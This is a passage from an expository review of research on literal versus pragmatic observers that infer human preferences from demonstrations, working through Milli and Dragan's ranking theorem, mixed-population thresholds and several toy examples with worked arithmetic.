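$$V(\sigma_1,\rho_1)\;\ge\;V(\sigma_1,\rho_0)\;\ge\;V(\sigma_0,\rho_0)\;\ge\;V(\sigma_0,\rho_1).$$

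The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. With a teaching person, the pragmatic observer does at least as well as the literal one, because $\rho_1$ is the best response to $\sigma_1$.
2. With a literal observer, the teaching person does at least as well as the literal one, because she adopts $\sigma_1$ only if it is no worse than $\sigma_0$ against that observer.
3. With a literal person, the literal observer does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because $\rho_0$ is the best response to $\sigma_0$.

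It follows that a literal observer with a teaching person never does worse than a pragmatic observer with a literal person.

The argument assumes that the observer best-responds to the person it expects, and that the person's next strategy is no worse than her last, even if it isn't her best response. It holds from any starting level, so an observer one level of reasoning behind the person does at least as well as an observer one level ahead of her.

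In the grass example, a literal observer that sees somebody take the pavement gives "grass is fine" a probability of 1/3, and a pragmatic observer gives it zero. One way to score the pairings is by the squared difference between the observer's belief and the truth (1 if grass is fine, 0 if it is off limits), averaged over the two equally likely cases. Lower scores are better. (These scores and the later calculations on the grass, thermostat and block examples are arithmetic on those examples, not results from the papers.)

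| | Literal observer | Pragmatic observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching person** | 1/18 | 0 |
| **Literal person** | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The score of 1/4 comes from literal people who don't mind the grass but happen to take the pavement. They make up a quarter of all cases, and the pragmatic observer is certain of the wrong answer each time. The literal observer makes a smaller error with a teaching person. When the grass is off limits, this observer still gives "fine" a probability of 1/3, which is an error of 1/9 in half the cases.

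The second premise can easily fail. In the paperclip game, a person whose only aim was to inform the observer earned less on average than an expert (68.11 against 69). The observer makes the same batches whichever of the two strategies it expects. If "teaching" means aiming only to inform and the payoff is reward, the teaching person does worse than the literal one, and the ranking fails. The theorem applies only if the person teaches well enough to raise the payoff.

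### How many people have to teach

Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation may be the safer choice. But the two mismatches differ in the person as well as in the observer, and a designer can choose only the observer. In the grass example, the scores for the two mismatches differ by 7/36, and 4/36 of that arises only because one person teaches and the other doesn't.

Suppose that a share $t$ of people teach and the rest are literal. The literal observer's average error is $t/18 + (1-t)/6$, and the pragmatic observer's is $(1-t)/4$. The pragmatic observer does better when

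$$\frac{1-t}{4} < \frac{t}{18} + \frac{1-t}{6}, \qquad\text{that is, when } t > \frac{3}{5}.$$

If more than 60 per cent of people teach, a designer choosing between these two observers should pick the pragmatic one. This is consistent with the theorem, which ranks the two mismatches but doesn't determine which observer is better for a mixed population.

The threshold depends on the details of the game. If both observers start out 90 per cent sure that grass is fine, it rises to about 85 per cent, because a pragmatic observer that wrongly drops to zero is then dropping from a higher starting belief. In the thermostat example, the average squared distance from the tenant's ideal is 2.65 for a teaching tenant with a pragmatic thermostat, 3.21 for a teaching tenant with a literal one, 4.33 when both are literal, and 4.90 for a literal tenant with a pragmatic thermostat. These distances follow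 the theorem's order. Being wrong about whether the tenant is teaching adds the same amount, 0.56, for either thermostat, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

The scoring rule also matters. If the observer only has to name the more likely possibility, both observers answer "off limits" after the pavement, so the designer's choice between them makes no difference.

### The coloured tiles again

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment, in which Ho and colleagues had asked one group to do the task and another to show a partner which colours were safe. They built a literal and a pragmatic observer from the model in Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper, using the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations. Both observers started with equal probability on each of the eight possible reward functions, and each one's answer was the reward function with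 the highest probability at the end. A random guess would be right one time in eight.

The two mismatches differed as the theorem predicts, with the pragmatic observer doing significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal observer did with people who were told to teach. The pragmatic observer should also have done better than the literal observer with people who were told to teach, but it did slightly worse. That difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence that the literal observer is better with such people. The more telling result is that the pragmatic observer had no advantage, even though its model came from research on these same demonstrations.

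When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic observer did better, as expected, so the problem was the difference between the model and the people. Some of the people told to teach may not have taught. The teaching model described only 70.0 per cent of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better description of 89.7 per cent of the people in the doing group.

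Milli and Dragan simulated this in two ways. In the first, each simulated person had a 70 per cent chance of following the teaching model and otherwise followed the literal model. The pragmatic observer's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal observer's hardly changed. In the second, people switched between the two models from one step to the next. An equal mixture of the two models best fitted the teaching group as a whole, and the pragmatic observer was right 97 per cent of the time with that mixture. When each simulated person instead had the mixture that best fitted one of the real people, the pragmatic observer's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. These individual mixtures tended to cluster around two values, so people seem to have differed in how much they taught.

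Mixed behaviour explains only part of the result. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic observer would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that literal interpretation is more robust to those departures.

In the original experiment, some participants took paths of more than 25 steps. Ho and colleagues fitted their teaching model separately for each of the eight reward functions. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how strongly a teacher favours the most convincing path, was 1 for five of the functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the others. Some of that spread may be noise, since they fitted three other settings at the same time. But if the strength of teaching really varies this much, an observer with one fixed model of teaching will misjudge many people.

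Literal interpretation has some independent support. In the 2016 experiment, people's teaching helped a literal learner quite unlike the one in the teaching model. The standard algorithm that learned more from the showing group searched a continuous range of reward weights, whereas the model's learner chooses among eight reward functions.

The 70 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent threshold in the grass example, because the two tasks differ. The 70 per cent figure also comes from people who were told to teach and had money at stake. If half of an observer's users resembled this group and half resembled the doing group, the teaching model would be the better description of only about 40 per cent of them.

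### Better prediction and worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic observer a more accurate model, in which people switch between teaching and literal behaviour, but its inferences did not improve. The mixed model predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model did. Adding even one per cent of the other model to a pure one improved the fit a great deal, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some actions that people took.

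To explain how this can happen, Milli and Dragan built a small example with two possible preferences, three acts and nine observations. The first two rows below count the observations, and the other rows give the probabilities that two competing models assign to each act.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed, people with $\theta_1$** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Observed, people with $\theta_2$** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
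| **Model 1, $\theta_1$** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Model 1, $\theta_2$** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Model 2, $\theta_1$** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Model 2, $\theta_2$** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The product of the probabilities that a model gives to the nine observed acts measures how well it predicts them. This product is four times as large for model 1 as for model 2, because model 2 underestimates how often people with $\theta_2$ choose act 3.

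To measure inference, apply Bayes' rule with equal priors and multiply the probabilities that the observer gives to the true preferences. Acts 1 and 3 identify the person's preferences under both models, so only the three cases of act 2 matter. Model 1 gives the truth a probability of 1/2 each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives it 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, and the product is 4/27, or about 0.148. The worse predictor is therefore better at inferring preferences. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many in the last product. That would reverse the result, but the paper's own table gives 4/27.)

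In this example, model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It does worse than model 2 only because the observer gives the two preferences equal priors, while six of the nine observations come from people with $\theta_2$. Model 2's error happens to compensate for this wrong prior. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 also reaches 0.148 and model 2 drops to 0.128. A wrong prior can't explain what went wrong with the tiles, because every participant played all eight reward functions, so equal priors were correct.

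The same thing can happen with a correct prior if neither model is perfect. Suppose everybody in the grass example sets off with the left foot. One model includes this fact but assumes that people who don't mind the grass take it nine times in ten, when they really do so half the time. Another has the right figure for the grass but gives each foot a probability of 1/2. The first model predicts whole walks better because it always predicts the correct foot, but the foot gives no information about what the person wants. After a walk on the pavement, the first model gives "fine" a probability of 0.09 instead of 1/3.

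Milli and Dragan suggest that something like this may have affected the pragmatic observer, but they don't show that it did. A designer could fit a model directly for accurate inference, but this is harder because the score for each observation then depends on how probable the act is under every possible preference, not only the true one.

### Whether a pragmatic observer leaves the person more control

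Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this criticism with a different argument for pragmatic interpretation. They contend that a pragmatic observer responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control over the result, whether or not the model of her is accurate. Their argument concerns which outcomes she can bring about, whereas Milli and Dragan compare the average payoff.

The one-round theorem of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assumes that the person is teaching and is perfectly rational. The claim that she keeps her control when the model is wrong appears in their discussion of earlier work, without a proof or an experiment. Their simulations vary how rational the person is but not whether she teaches.

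Their block example can be used to check the claim. There, a literal person always puts her block at the side for the low shape, but for the tall one she puts it on top half the time. Take a prior probability for the low shape below 1/3, where the literal observer always ends up building the tall one. The average rewards are:

| | Literal observer | Pragmatic observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching person, wants the low shape** | 0 | 2 |
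| **Teaching person, wants the tall shape** | 2 | 2 |
| **Literal person, wants the low shape** | 0 | 2 |
| **Literal person, wants the tall shape** | 2 | 1 |

A literal person who wants the low shape gains as much from the pragmatic observer as a teaching person does, which supports the claim. But a literal person who wants the tall shape loses. Half the time she puts her block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the observer completes the low shape. She doesn't know that her placement now decides the shape, so she sometimes chooses the wrong one by accident.

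Let $b$ be the prior probability of the low shape. Literal people average $1+b$ with the pragmatic observer and $2(1-b)$ with the literal one, which is more whenever $b$ is below 1/3. Teaching people average 2 and $2(1-b)$. The pragmatic observer is therefore better for the whole population only if the share who teach is above

$$\frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

This is 89 per cent at $b = 0.05$, 50 per cent at $b = 0.2$ and 14 per cent at $b = 0.3$. All these cases satisfy the premises of Milli and Dragan's theorem, which is further evidence that the theorem can't determine which observer a designer should choose.

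A person's control over the result still matters. Someone who gets the low shape by mistake can learn to put her block on top next time, and she loses nothing by doing so, but someone who wants the low shape from the literal observer can't get it by any act. If people use the same robot many times, the mistakes they can correct matter less than the ones they can't. This argument assumes that they notice what went wrong, and it applies to experienced users rather than new ones.

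The wider claim that pragmatic observers respond more to the person is false in some games. In the paperclip game, the literal and pragmatic observers make the same batches. Putting on a jumper raises the temperature by five degrees whether the thermostat is literal or pragmatic.

Pragmatic observers can be overconfident too. After one walk on the pavement, the pragmatic observer in the grass example is certain that grass is off limits. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, the literal observer's belief that grass is fine rises from 1/3 to 1. The pragmatic observer has already ruled this out, so Bayes' rule gives it zero divided by zero. It can therefore be harder to correct than the literal observer, though a little noise in its model of the person would let it recover.

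### Working out how much a person is teaching

An observer doesn't have to assume that everybody teaches or that nobody does. If it knows the share $t$ of people who teach, its belief that grass is fine after seeing the pavement should be $(1-t)/(3-t)$, which falls from 1/3 when nobody teaches to zero when everybody does. It could do better still if it knew whether each person was teaching. The average squared errors are:

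| People who teach | Literal observer | Pragmatic observer | Observer that knows the share | Observer that knows who teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.117 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

Knowing the share helps most when the population is evenly mixed. When nearly everybody behaves the same way, the better of the two simple observers is almost as good as one that knows the share.

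An observer can use Bayes' rule to learn both whether a person is teaching and what she prefers. Suppose it starts by assuming that she is equally likely to be teaching or literal, and that grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits. On Monday she takes the pavement. The probability that grass is fine falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the probability that she is teaching falls from 1/2 to 2/5, because a literal person takes the pavement more often. On Tuesday she crosses the grass. The observer now knows that grass is fine and that she wasn't teaching on Monday, because a teacher would have crossed it then. If she later avoids a gravel path, the observer should treat that as a literal person's choice.

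This works only if people are fairly consistent. Somebody who teaches on Monday and hurries on Tuesday would mislead the observer. The clustering in Milli and Dragan's individual estimates suggests that people may be consistent, at least within one experiment. Milli and Dragan describe their attempted repair as an observer that estimates how much each person teaches, but the accuracy they plot is for one mixture shared by everyone, so it is little evidence of how well an observer would do if it learned this person by person.

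Caselles-Dupré and colleagues later compared all four pairings using simulated robot arms. Their experiment does not test the theorem, because the "pragmatic" learner has no model of the teacher. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two mismatches ranked in the opposite order from the theorem's. With 500, their scores were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72, and with 1,000 the order matched the theorem's. The researchers suggest that a future learner could detect whether its teacher is teaching.

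Milli and Dragan prefer to keep the observer simple and help people teach it. In the grass example, two thirds of the error disappears when a literal person starts to teach, even though the observer still interprets her literally. They add that people may find simpler robots easier to teach.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a study of this kind with a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot only asks for demonstrations. In another, it first carries out the task as it currently understands it. In the third, it says which feature of the task it is unsure about. Participants give three demonstrations for each task, and the researchers train a reward function on them with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which interprets every demonstration literally. The explanation in the third condition always names the right feature, so the study tests whether people can use accurate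 guidance rather than whether the robot can identify what it doesn't know. A request like this could also help a pragmatic observer, because a person who has just heard what the robot needs to know is more likely to be teaching when she responds.
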